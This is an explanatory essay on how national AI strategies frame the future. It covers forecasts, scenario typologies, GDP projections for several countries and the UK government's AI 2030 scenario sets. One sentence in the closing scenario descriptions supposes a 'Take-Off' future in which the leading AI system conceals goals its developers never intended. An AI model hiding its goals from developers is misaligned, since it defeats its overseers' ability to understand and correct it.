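# How national AI strategies treat the future: prediction, exploration and goals

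## National AI strategies, safety institutes and three questions about the future

A national AI strategy is an official document that sets a country's goals and measures for artificial intelligence. Canada launched the first in 2017, and there were 95 by the end of 2025. Every strategy has to deal with the future, but strategies can do so in quite different ways. A ministry can say that AI will change the labour market, that AI could change it in several directions and the country should prepare for each, or that the country should become a place where AI raises wages. Futures studies, the academic field that examines how people forecast, imagine and plan for the future, has names for these approaches. The names were not created for government AI documents, but they apply to them fairly well.

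### What counts as a strategy

The number of national AI strategies depends on how they are counted. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) counted a document only if it dealt strictly with AI and covered an entire country. This excludes digital strategies that have a part on AI and plans for a single sector, such as the AI strategy of Canada's defence department. A document can qualify whatever its title, including "action plan" or "policy framework". Faveri and Bhasin reviewed 205 countries, including some that are not UN members, and found 95 with a published strategy, another 30 with one in progress and five where the government had called for one. They listed three regional strategies separately, for the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

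Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries with a strategy at the end of 2020 and 68 at the end of 2022. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University, puts the December 2020 number much lower, at more than 30 countries and regions besides Canada. Faveri and Bhasin remark that other lists are out of date or define a national strategy differently, and either would explain the gap. The figure of 95 therefore depends on the counting rule used, but both counts begin with Canada in 2017 and rise steeply afterwards.

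Canada began modestly, with a strategy that was in substance a research-funding programme. The Government of Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) announced a budget proposal of C$125 million for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, to be delivered by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). CIFAR's web page *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* gave four goals, the first of which was to increase the number of AI researchers and skilled graduates. The government's summary of the same title lists research chairs, national research and training programmes, and three institutes for 2017 to 2022: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

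Canada published its new *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) in June 2026, after advice from a task force of 28 experts and a public consultation that drew more than 11,000 submissions. Its six pillars include privacy and online-safety law, AI training for citizens, domestic computing infrastructure, support for Canadian AI companies and alliances abroad. The promised outcomes include up to 250,000 new jobs through AI adoption by 2031, a world-leading supercomputer by the same year, and a rise in the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. In *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, a report for The Canadian Press, Baxter (2026) found the document high-level and light on timelines and details. Since the outcomes do have dates, this criticism presumably concerns how the government plans to achieve them.

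Other countries have moved the same way. According to Faveri and Bhasin, the few technologically advanced states that published strategies between 2017 and 2019 focused on research funding, talent and broad ethical commitments. Most major economies have published or are now writing second-generation plans, which give more weight to computing power, control over national data and safety frameworks.

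Faveri and Bhasin read 74 national AI strategies closely and recorded which goals, approaches and principles appeared in each. Support for national AI research appeared in 71 and a commitment to ethical use of AI in 68. Building national capacity was a goal in 61, and becoming a leader in AI in 59. Human rights appeared as a goal in only 23 and national security in 15, while legislation and public consultation each featured in fewer than 30. A strategy with one sentence on ethics counts the same as one with a chapter on it, so the count of 68 is stronger evidence that the strategies use similar language about ethics than that they share a concern for it.

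### What a safety institute is for

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks; some now have "security" or "standards" in their names instead of "safety". The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) finds that all three are technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, not AI in general, and no regulatory powers. Their main activity is evaluation, which means running a system through tasks to learn what it can do, especially whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. They also do research, work on technical standards, and cooperate with companies and other governments.

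Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute in October 2024, but it was already unclear which bodies belonged in the group. They set the EU's AI Office apart from the first wave because it regulates the whole European market as well as testing models. They presented their account as a simplified snapshot, and two years on it is best read as a description of how the institutes began.

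In a national strategy, a government commits itself to goals and names the money, laws or agencies meant to achieve them. Staff at a safety institute report the results of their tests and have no power to order anyone to act on them. Their remit is also much narrower, and Araujo and colleagues record the criticism that this specialisation may neglect competitiveness and fairness, which strategies cover at length. Institutes that write guidelines for developers do prescribe something, though only mildly.

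Strategy writers need a picture of the future that justifies the spending and guides the ministries. Evaluators start from a model that exists now, and they consider the future because the next model will differ from it. At the Bletchley summit of November 2023, which led to the institutes, governments declared jointly that the capabilities of the most advanced systems are not fully understood and are "therefore hard to predict".

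### Probable, possible and preferable futures

In 1981 Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, a research organisation in the United States, published an article that tried to define the boundaries of futures studies. It rested on three premises, which Voros (2001) restates for beginners in *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios*: the future is not predetermined, it is not predictable, and people can influence it through their present choices. Voros argues that the second premise would hold even if the first were false, because nobody could collect exact enough information to predict a predetermined future. The premises lead to Amara's well-known division of work on the future into estimating which futures are *probable*, mapping which are *possible*, and deciding which is *preferable*.

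The categories overlap, and a future can move between them. Voros gives the example of the Moon landing. For President Kennedy in 1961, it was a preferable future but barely possible, since nobody yet knew how to do it. Engineers developed that knowledge during the 1960s, and the landing became plausible, then probable, then a fact. A government's stated goal can likewise be very unlikely, and stating it may help make it more likely.

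The scheme is awkward, though, because it includes probable futures while holding that the future cannot be predicted. Voros takes the strict view that serious futurists do not predict at all. The encyclopedia article *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity* quotes an older answer from Eric Jantsch, who in 1967 defined a forecast as a probabilistic statement made with relatively high confidence. By this definition, a forecaster claims that something is likely without claiming to know it. Readers of government documents need Jantsch's more tolerant view, because ministries forecast constantly.

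Amara sorted futures into probable, possible and preferable. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) kept the three categories but sorted by the question that the user of a scenario wants answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how a specific target can be reached. A scenario in the usual sense is a coherent description of one possible future, usually one of a set and with no probability attached. The paper also uses the word for forecasts, because many practitioners do, and acknowledges that pioneers such as Herman Kahn would have objected. Sorting by question matters for classifying texts because the same future can fall under any of the three categories. A forecaster can expect an economy without office clerks, a planner can prepare for it as one case among four, and a campaigner for shorter working lives can demand it. The wording of a text usually shows which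 question it addresses.

This typology is one of many. Hughes (2011), in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, compared thirteen and concluded that researchers had not agreed on a single scheme, although the distinction between possible, probable and preferable futures recurred. Some of the alternatives that Börjeson and colleagues discuss sort studies by their authors' theory of knowledge, from a positivist belief in objective trends to the view that all knowledge is biased. Those schemes may go deeper, but ministries seldom publish their theory of knowledge, so readers would have to guess it.

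The three questions from scenario studies give three framings for government documents. In a **predictive framing**, the writers treat the future as something to forecast and ask "what will happen?" In an **exploratory framing**, they treat it as several possibilities to prepare for and ask "what could happen?" In a **normative framing**, they treat it as something to choose and bring about, and ask "what should happen, and how do we get there?" This last question is a little wider than the one in Börjeson and colleagues, who take the target as given and ask only how to reach it, because the writers of a strategy must also choose the target.

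### Six subtypes

Börjeson and colleagues split each category into two subtypes. The table gives the question each subtype answers and an example sentence a government might write about AI and jobs. All six sentences and the numbers in them are invented.

| Framing | Subtype | What the user wants to know | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the most likely development unfolds? | "By 2032 AI will do the work of one office clerk in ten." |
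| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if some specified event occurs? | "If the big banks hand their back offices to AI next year, one clerk in five will be out of work by 2032; if they wait, one in twenty will." |
| Exploratory | External | What can happen to the factors we do not control? | "By 2045 foreign AI firms could have emptied our offices, or they could have priced their systems so high that most employers still hire people." |
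| Exploratory | Strategic | What can happen if we act in a certain way? | "If we pay for mass retraining, former clerks could fill the gaps in care work, or they could find that robots got there first." |
| Normative | Preserving | How can we reach the target by adjusting the present situation? | "We will keep unemployment under 5% until 2035 by enlarging the job centres and training grants we already have." |
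| Normative | Transforming | How can we reach the target when the present structure blocks the change? | "By 2055 nobody will need a job to live decently, so by 2035 we must stop tying pensions to employment." |

A forecast relies on one expected line of development. In their working paper *The Field of Scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo note that forecasts suit the short term best, while there is still little uncertainty about outside conditions. A what-if scenario is a set of forecasts that diverge at one event, such as the banks' decision in the invented sentence. The event may be external or the user's own decision, and none of the branches has to be the most likely.

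External scenarios deliberately leave out policy. The user describes several ways the world might develop, then tests planned policies against each of them to find one that works in all of them, which the literature calls a robust strategy. In strategic scenarios, the user fixes a policy decision, here mass retraining, and traces its effects as external conditions vary. Both types resemble what-if scenarios, and Goeminne and Mutombo admit that the distinction can be hard to draw. Exploratory work normally covers a longer period and describes futures that differ in structure. The sentence about the banks would count as exploratory if it extended to 2045 and described two different economies.

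Which factors are external depends on who is asking, as Hughes's history of scenario work illustrates. At RAND, the research organisation that served the US Air Force after 1945, analysts mostly asked how American strategy should cope with events outside American control. In France, from 1957, the school called *la prospective* wrote for a government planning its own country, and looked for points where that government could intervene. For most countries, the pace at which the leading AI companies improve their models is an external factor. For the few governments that host such companies, it is at least partly internal, since they could license, subsidise or slow the work. The same sentence about ever more capable AI could therefore be an external scenario for Portugal and a strategic one for the United States.

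The two normative subtypes differ in whether existing institutions can deliver the target. If they can, planners write a preserving scenario and look for the most efficient mix of adjustments, such as bigger job centres. A transforming scenario is for targets that require a break with the present structure, such as cutting the link between work and social insurance. Transforming scenarios usually rely on backcasting, which means starting from the desired future and working back to the steps that would lead to it, and they tend to look 25 to 50 years ahead.

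One study can contain several types of scenario, according to Börjeson and colleagues. Aalto University's teaching page *Scenarios* advises students to treat the subtypes as rough landmarks, and Goeminne and Mutombo expect most real scenarios to be hybrids. National strategies are surely mixed too. The Canadian strategy of 2026 cites a forecast that wider use and commercialisation of AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year even without the strategy. It also sets the 60% adoption target for 2034, and it promises agility in the face of technological and geopolitical forces that drive change "in unexpected ways". Under the three questions, the first passage is predictive and the second is normative. The third only leans towards the exploratory, because it acknowledges uncertainty without describing any alternative futures. These labels are an interpretation, not the result of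 formal coding. A grid suits such mixtures better than a list of types, and the futures researcher Matti Minkkinen and colleagues have built one.

### A goal is not a principle

Futures researchers use the word "normative" more narrowly than philosophers and lawyers do. Philosophers and lawyers use it for anything that concerns what ought to be, so for them "AI must be fair" is clearly normative. In the typologies that Hughes reviewed, a normative scenario has to describe an outcome, and its makers must have consciously let a set of values shape that outcome.

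"We will lead in AI by 2030" is a goal, because it describes a future that the government means to bring about. "AI must be fair" is a constraint that applies to every future, whether the country leads the world in AI or buys all its systems abroad. One way to tell a goal from a constraint is to ask whether the job could ever be finished. Officials can establish in 2030 whether the country leads, but they can never mark fairness as complete, because a system that treats people fairly one day can treat them unfairly the next.

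Faveri and Bhasin make nearly the same distinction in terms from policy design. Their policy goals define what a policy is to accomplish, and their policy principles are the values that people should uphold throughout. The distinction matters because ethical use appears as a principle in 68 of the 74 strategies. A coder who counted every ethical commitment as a normative framing would give almost every strategy that label, and it would no longer help to tell them apart.

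The 59 strategies that aim for AI leadership cannot all succeed, at least if leading means being ahead of most others, though some aim to lead only a region. Kenya's 2025 strategy, for example, aims to make the country Africa's leading AI hub. As forecasts, the 59 statements would be jointly absurd, but there is nothing wrong with them as goals, since several countries can try to lead even if not all of them can succeed.

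English uses "will" both for what the speaker expects and for what the speaker intends, and officials have good reason to blur the two. The University of Waterloo's *Canada funds $125 million pan-Canadian artificial intelligence strategy* (2017) reported that the new strategy "will cement Canada's position as a world leader in AI". This is probably both a forecast of what the money will do and a statement of what it is for. A reader who has to choose should look at the surrounding text, where evidence and probabilities point to a forecast, while measures and deadlines point to a goal. Goals and principles can also appear in the same sentence. The Canadian strategy of 2026 promises all post-secondary students access to trusted AI agents. Universal access is a state that a government can reach, so on this reading the promise is a normative framing, and "trusted" adds a principle about the means.

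### Why the framing might matter

The way a strategy frames the future plausibly affects what the government then does, because each framing makes some policy instruments (funding, law, information, a new agency) look natural and others irrelevant. A ministry convinced that AI *will* replace a tenth of clerks sees no decision to make about the replacement itself, so it turns to the consequences, through unemployment benefit, retraining and perhaps early retirement. If the ministry believes that AI *could* replace a tenth or half of them, it has reason to prefer measures that it can scale up or withdraw, and to pay somebody to watch for signs of which outcome is becoming more likely. If it has decided that clerks *should* keep their jobs with AI as their assistant, it can try to influence the replacement itself through tax, procurement or labour law.

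The idea is not new. Pierre Massé, who brought *la prospective* into French national planning in the 1960s, wanted "desirable ends" to act as a lever on the present. Hughes explains that the state was powerful but not all-powerful, so it needed other people to share the goal. Goeminne and Mutombo trace a related line of thought from the sociologist Fred Polak, who held that optimistic images of the future inspire people to act. Goeminne and Mutombo describe that power as presumed.

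The idea that a strategy's framing of the future shapes its measures remains a hypothesis for AI strategies too, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The causation could run the other way. Officials often know which measures they can afford before anybody drafts the opening chapter, and a government that has settled on research grants will naturally describe a future in which research grants succeed. A third factor could also produce both, since a rich country with a large AI industry may write confident goals and spend heavily without one causing the other. Or the language may have little connection to the measures. Faveri and Bhasin found that strategies increasingly used similar language about ethics, but the specific commitments that would put it into effect, such as those to human dignity or inclusion, each appeared in fewer than 35 of the 74 strategies. They coded principles rather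 than framings, so the finding does not settle the question, but it does show that governments can use the same language without adopting the same policies.

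## Predictive framing: what will happen

Readers can find out whether a government's prediction came true only if the prediction includes four things. The first is an outcome specific enough that two people looking back would agree on whether it had occurred. The others are a date, a degree of confidence (a probability, a range or at least a word such as "likely"), and a way to check the outcome, such as a named statistic. This invented example has all four: "We think it 70% likely that the labour force survey for 2030 will show fewer than 400,000 office clerks."

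*Six foresight frames* (Minkkinen, Auffermann and Ahokas, 2019), a futures research paper, similarly describes predictive work as calculating or judging the probabilities of future outcomes. Few of the forecasts in AI strategies come with a probability. A typical forecast, in Russia's strategy of October 2019, is that the world market for AI products, which stood at $21.5 billion in 2018, "in the opinion of experts, will reach almost $140 billion by 2024" (translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*, 2019).

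That sentence gives an outcome and a date, but it does not name the experts or define an AI product. When Putin presented the strategy, he gave a figure of roughly $500 billion for the same year, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Adopts National Strategy for Development of Artificial Intelligence*. The two figures probably cover different sets of products. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2024 would have had to choose a definition first, and that choice could have decided whether the forecast was judged correct.

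### How PwC arrived at 14%

The consulting firm PwC published an economic forecast about AI in June 2017 that has remained in use for an unusually long time. PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) explains the method. The firm's economists estimated AI's effect on firms' productivity from a statistical analysis of labour productivity and from PwC's earlier work on which jobs machines could take over. For consumers, PwC and the German research organisation Fraunhofer scored product lines on how far AI could improve quality, personalise the product and save the buyer time. The economists then assumed a pace of adoption and entered these inputs into a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates how firms, households and governments across the world trade and respond to one another.

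The economists projected that world GDP would be about $114 trillion in 2030 without the new AI. With it, GDP "could be up to 14% higher", a gain of $15.7 trillion. They also ran three less favourable cases. The gain in 2030 fell to 9.8% if the world took ten years longer to reach the same level of adoption, to 12.5% if adoption came late and then rose steeply, and to 13.3% if consumers valued better products 35% less than expected. None of these cases lowers AI's estimated effect on firms' productivity, so the real uncertainty is wider than the range from 9.8% to 14%.

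PwC warned that the gain might never be visible in growth figures, because trade policy, financial crises or commodity prices could amplify it or cancel it out. A deeper difficulty is that the forecast compares world GDP with AI to world GDP without it, and only one of these can be observed. If world GDP reaches $125 trillion in 2030, a sceptic can say that AI added less than 10%, and a believer can reply that without AI the total would have been $110 trillion.

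Chainey (2017), in *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030*, dropped the hedges and told readers of the World Economic Forum's website that GDP "will be 14% higher in 2030". Eight years later, The Free Press Journal's *AI likely to add $15.7 trillion to global GDP by 2030* reported the same number from a new study by an Indian business federation and Boston Consulting Group. The economists had calculated that number before ChatGPT's release, using adoption data from 2017 or earlier.

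PwC estimated that AI would affect 326 million jobs in 2030, meaning jobs that will come to depend on AI or be heavily affected by it, not new jobs. The figure includes both a clerk who loses her job and one who gets a pay rise, so it gives little indication of whether workers will be better or worse off.

### The numbers governments quote

PwC's *Gaining National Competitive Advantage through Artificial Intelligence* uses the company's own $15.7 trillion forecast to explain why governments take an interest in AI policy. The Russian, German and Indian governments have quoted similar forecasts. Besides the market figure, the Russian strategy cites a forecast, again from unnamed experts, that AI would add at least $1 trillion to world economic growth in 2024.

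The German government's web page on its 2018 strategy, de.digital's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, opens with a forecast that AI will add about €32 billion to manufacturing output "over the next five years". The forecast comes from *Potenziale der künstlichen Intelligenz im produzierenden Gewerbe in Deutschland* (Seifert, Bürger and colleagues, 2018), a study for the economics ministry. Broader estimates for Germany vary widely. PwC's *Auswirkungen der Nutzung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland* estimates that AI will raise GDP by 11.3%, or about €430 billion, by 2030. IW Consult's *Der digitale Faktor* (2023), a study commissioned by Google, puts generative AI's possible contribution at €330 billion "in future", provided that at least half of all firms use it. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, from the government's own technology programme, Hightech Agenda Deutschland, cites estimates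 from €53 billion by 2032 to €440 billion in 2034. The higher estimate is about eight times the lower, a difference too large to be explained by two more years of growth.

In India, the government's business site IndBiz (2017) reported a forecast by the consulting firm Accenture that AI would add $957 billion to the economy and raise national income by 15% by 2035. In 2025 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a report with larger numbers. In coverage of that report, Outlook Business' *Increased adoption of AI can add USD 500-600 billion to GDP* led with the gain from adoption in industry alone, while IANS's *AI could add $1.9 trillion to Indian economy by 2035* gave a figure more than three times as large.

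Deccan Chronicle's *AI Can Add $1.4-$1.7 Trillion to GDP by 2035* reports that India's GDP would reach $6.6 trillion in 2035 at its current growth rate, while the government's vision requires $8.3 trillion. The difference is $1.7 trillion, the top of the range given for AI. The government's Press Information Bureau then announced that AI "could add $1.7 trillion to India's economy by 2035". It looks as though somebody subtracted the projection from the goal and attributed the difference to AI. According to AI Spectrum India's *NITI Aayog's new AI report projects $600 billion GDP boost by 2035*, the NITI Aayog report draws on analysis by McKinsey and is not an official national strategy.

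The table compares the wording of these statements, not the studies behind them. The selection is illustrative.

| Statement | Outcome | Date | Confidence, as worded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, world | GDP up to 14% higher ($15.7 trillion) | 2030 | "could" |
| Russian strategy, world | At least $1 trillion of growth from AI | 2024 | "it is anticipated" |
| Outlook Business on NITI Aayog, world | $17–26 trillion | Next decade, from 2025 | "expected" |
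| de.digital, Germany | About €32 billion more manufacturing output | "Next five years" | "will" |
| PwC, Germany | GDP 11.3% higher (€430 billion) | 2030 | "can" |
| IW Consult, Germany | €330 billion | "In future" | "could", if half of firms use it |
| Hightech Agenda Deutschland, Germany | €53 billion to €440 billion | 2032 to 2034 | "estimates range" |
| IndBiz, India | $957 billion | 2035 | "touted to" |
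| Press Information Bureau, India | $1.7 trillion | 2035 | "could" |

On this reading, none of the nine statements has all four marks. All of them give an outcome, and most give a usable date. Usually only the verb indicates confidence. "Up to" is worse than no hedge, since a gain of zero would satisfy it. No statement names the statistic that would show whether the prediction came true.

Yearly growth rates are easier to compare than totals. PwC's 14% is about 1% a year from 2017 to 2030. Accenture's forecast for India was 1.3 percentage points a year. In a speech that TASS reported shortly before the Russian strategy came out, Putin quoted experts who expected AI to add 1.2% a year to world GDP for decades. The forecast in Canada's 2026 strategy is for labour productivity, not GDP, and ranges from 0.3% to 1.1% a year, or 3% to 12% over ten years. The top of that range is close to the older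 forecasts, but the bottom is less than a third of them.

### From a forecast to "act now"

Strategies seldom quote such numbers for their own sake. The numbers usually support an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will spread through the economy.
2. Where it spreads, it will raise output by some large amount.
3. The countries that adopt it early will take most of the gain.
4. So the government should act now.

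The Russian strategy follows this order almost exactly. It describes the accelerating use of AI worldwide and the $1 trillion figure, then warns that a few leading participants are building barriers against everyone else, and concludes that carrying out the strategy is "a necessary condition" for joining the world leaders.

**AI will spread.** This is the safest premise. It is weaker than the claim that AI is inevitable, since AI might spread partly because governments pay for it. In March 2025, 42% of German industrial companies used AI in production and another 35% planned to, according to *Industrie 4.0* (2025), by the industry association Bitkom. The spread is hard to measure, however. Seifert and colleagues quote a 2017 survey in which 46% of German companies used AI, but their own survey of manufacturers the following winter found an average of 25% among large firms and 15% among small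 and medium-sized ones. The surveys asked different firms different questions, and the earlier one counted voice assistants and software for routine office work.

Forecasts of how much AI will raise output are difficult because they must estimate how using AI affects output. IW Consult calculated that generative AI could save the average German worker 100 hours a year, but added that the economy gains only if people spend those hours on more productive work. Whether they do depends on managers, demand and the labour market, so a forecaster who knew the exact adoption rate would still have to guess the effect on output.

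**Early adopters take most of the gain.** The best support for this premise seems to be PwC's finding that China and North America will receive almost 70% of the worldwide gain, but only the North American result has much to do with readiness to adopt. PwC attributes China's gain mainly to its low starting productivity, which leaves more room for improvement.

The premise also conflates the gain from selling AI with the gain from using it. Russian planners, in a document that CSET translated as *Development of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that competing countries would divide the world market for AI products among themselves. That warning is about selling AI, where early firms may well lock out late ones. PwC's $15.7 trillion comes from using AI, and most of the gain in 2030 comes through consumers, who get better and cheaper products. A country that buys foreign AI five years late loses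 five years of benefit, but it may also get a better product for less money. The argument depends on combining the size of the gain from using AI with the urgency of competing to sell it.

Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion that governments should act now needs a forecast of what policy would change. PwC's economists treated government policy as passive in their model, so the 14% is roughly what they expected without any special effort by governments, and it doesn't show what an AI strategy would add. A what-if forecast could show this, and there are a few. DW, the German broadcaster, reported in November 2018 that McKinsey had warned Germany's GDP might fall up to a third short of its 2030 target if industry took up AI too slowly. The Russian strategy includes a similar warning, without a number, that the country will lag behind economically and technologically if it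 neglects AI. Yet CSET's *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019) found no concrete deadlines, budget or enforcement mechanisms in the plan.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economic forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can affect what they predict. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a sound bank whose depositors hear that it is about to fail, withdraw their money and so make it fail. He had described the opposite case in 1936. Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate and workers would become poorer helped workers to organise, which slowed the process.

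A prediction about AI can help to bring about what it predicts, or help to prevent it. If a ministry announces that AI will add €32 billion to manufacturing, some factory owners may believe it and invest, which helps to produce the gain. If it announces that AI will eliminate a tenth of clerical jobs, school-leavers may avoid clerical training and parliament may fund retraining, so that the unemployment never occurs. The forecast would then have been wrong but useful. The premise that early adopters will gain an advantage would become false if every country acted on it, because none would be ahead of the others.

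A government's forecast about its own policy area is hard to score because the government is predicting its own behaviour as well as everyone else's. A government might forecast high growth from AI and then spend billions on AI. If growth comes, nobody can easily tell whether the forecasters were right about the technology or the spending caused the growth. If growth doesn't come, the government can say that things would have been worse without the spending. Canada's strategy handles this better than most, because its productivity forecast describes what would happen without the strategy. A second forecast of productivity with the strategy would show readers what the government expects to get for its money, although only one of the two forecasts could be compared with events.

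The forecasters also have a commercial interest in AI. PwC wrote that it was using its results to help clients, and Accenture and McKinsey advise companies on AI too. This does not make their forecasts wrong, but a ministry that wants to justify an AI budget has little reason to look for lower ones.

### Germany's forecast for 2019 to 2023

The German forecast period, 2019 to 2023, has now ended. Seifert and colleagues had no data on AI's effect in German factories, so they started from a 2017 model by Purdy and Daugherty, in which AI's extra growth in manufacturing reaches 2.3% a year by 2035. They interpolated linearly back to the forecast period and got an average of 0.69% a year. (The arithmetic fits a line that starts at zero in 2015.) They assumed that the sector would grow by 1.5% a year without AI. Together, these rates gave €68.8 billion of ordinary growth and €31.8 billion from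 AI, about a third of the total. As a check, they noted that 0.69% lay within the range of 0.2% to 1.0% that Chen and colleagues had estimated in 2016, partly from the history of mobile phones, broadband and industrial robots.

Together the two rates imply that the sector would grow by about 11% in five years, but Lehmann, Linz and Wollmershäuser (2025), in *Strukturwandel im Verarbeitenden Gewerbe*, found that real value added in German manufacturing had fallen by almost 3% since 2018. The production index, which mainly measures the goods that factories make, was about 13% lower in 2024 than in 2018. Lehmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the two measures to manufacturers selling more services with their goods and outsourcing more of the manufacturing. Their figures run a year longer than the forecast, and the forecast's term for the sector, *produzierendes Gewerbe*, can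 also include construction and energy, but neither difference is likely to account for the gap between the forecast and the outcome.

The assumption about ordinary growth, which had nothing to do with AI, proved wrong. No forecaster in July 2018 could reasonably have allowed for the pandemic or the later jump in energy prices. The outcome neither confirms nor refutes the €31.8 billion forecast, because manufacturing might have shrunk further without AI. But the claim that AI would account for a third of the sector's growth no longer means anything, because the sector did not grow.

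Seifert and colleagues' survey is a better test. Between 40% and 69% of manufacturers, depending on the department, planned to use AI by 2023. More than a year after that deadline, Bitkom's figure for production was 42%, near the bottom of the range. Companies adopted AI, but probably more slowly than they had planned, although these two surveys are no more comparable than the ones from 2017.

The de.digital page uses a name for the economics ministry that dates from December 2021, so somebody edited the text after that date. The edited page still forecast €32 billion "over the next five years", although three of the five had already passed. By May 2025 there was a newer estimate by IW Consult, given in slides that the German Federal Government (2025) published, that generative AI could raise manufacturing value added by €56 billion, or 7.8%.

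### What planners need numbers for

Ministries cannot stop forecasting, because every budget contains a forecast, whether or not anybody writes it down. A grid operator deciding this year on a power line that takes eight years to build must assume some level of demand from data centres. If the operator doesn't predict that demand, the line's capacity will be a guess or a copy of last year's figure. Colleagues can at least challenge an explicit forecast.

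Training has the same problem. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) promised at least 100 new AI professorships, around €3 billion up to 2025, and a new system for monitoring skills to guide policy on skilled labour. The government had to decide how many professorships were needed. *AI and national strategies*, published by the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation (ORF), also makes a political case for prediction, arguing that governments that fail to foresee changes in the job market, and then fail to provide opportunities, will face a backlash from voters.

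These are good reasons for forecasts, but mostly for narrow ones. Minkkinen and colleagues consider prediction reasonable in comparatively closed systems, where outside events matter little, and potentially dangerous when planners treat an unpredictable situation as predictable. The time horizon is only part of the difference, since climate models look very far ahead and some economic forecasts fail within a year. The number of applications for AI degrees next autumn depends on a few things that a ministry can watch, while world GDP in 2030 depends on nearly everything. A ministry that expects 40,000 applicants and gets 25,000 will know within months and can move the money, but one that relies on the $15.7 trillion forecast will get no such correction.

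## Exploratory framing: what could happen

A ministry that cannot get a reliable forecast can instead describe several futures and ask how its plans would fare in each. The fullest government example of this for AI comes from the UK Government Office for Science, which works for the government's chief scientific adviser. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes five futures for 2030. The office made them in 2023 to inform the Bletchley summit but did not publish them until April 2025. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced them with an updated five in June 2026.

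### How to build a scenario set

Planners begin by choosing critical uncertainties, factors that matter greatly and could go either way, and use them to make the scenarios differ. With help from more than 70 experts, the Government Office for Science listed 27 candidates and grouped them into five: how capable AI systems become, who owns and can access them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how well countries cooperate.

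The office assumed that developments its experts thought fairly certain, such as further improvement in the most advanced models, would happen in all five scenarios. A set of scenarios therefore depends on shared forecasts, and if one of those forecasts is wrong, every scenario is wrong in the same way.

The staff wrote two plausible extreme outcomes for each of the five uncertainties, then combined them. For ownership, for example, either a few big companies control access to the best systems, or start-ups and open-source developers compete with them. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. To shorten the list, the staff compared each outcome with every other and discarded combinations containing outcomes that made no sense together, a technique called morphological analysis. The list shrinks quickly because each incompatible pair rules out 8 of the 32 combinations.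 Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

The staff then wrote a narrative for each combination, including the events that might lead to it. In one of the 2023 scenarios, a conflict interrupts the supply of advanced chips and only the largest companies can afford those that remain. Open-source researchers learn to manage with less computing power, and in the late 2020s they release powerful AI agents that nobody can withdraw.

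Finally, policy teams test their plans against the narratives, which leave out any new action by the UK government so that a team can add its own policy and see what changes. This makes them external scenarios in the typology of Börjeson and colleagues. For each narrative, the team asks what would make the policy easier or harder to deliver, whether people in 2030 would call it a success, who would gain or lose, and what officials would need to start, stop or change now. The team then compares the answers across all five.

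### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The Government Office for Science says it made the update because AI systems had become much more capable, investment and use had grown, and international politics had shifted. It kept the method and nearly all the uncertainties but rewrote the evidence and every narrative. After comments from reviewers, it made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, because the first set had mixed up how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. It also moved limits on computing power and data from the ownership uncertainty to the capability uncertainty, which they affect more directly.

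Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. A high security score means that AI systems mostly do what their operators intend and defences contain most misuse. A high labour displacement score means that AI mainly replaces workers.

| 2026 scenario | Nearest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
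| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the narrative headings. An annex to the same document gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead, so a one-point difference probably means little.

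In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028, a market correction hits AI companies, and employers allow AI systems little autonomy. Open Frontier has the same slowdown, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best proprietary ones, which spreads both the economic benefits and the means of attack. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, yet people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment remains stable. AI is equally capable in Transformation Economy, but two American companies hold nearly the whole market and only half of the workers who lose their jobs find new ones. In Take-Off, AI systems outperform experts at almost every cognitive task from 2029, and the leading system conceals goals that its developers never meant to give it.

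The most useful feature of the new set is its two pairs of scenarios with equal AI capability. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy start from the same technology, so the difference between an economic boom and mass unemployment must come from other factors, such as market structure, international standards and employers' choices. A minister can influence some of these, whereas the pace of AI research is mostly outside British control.

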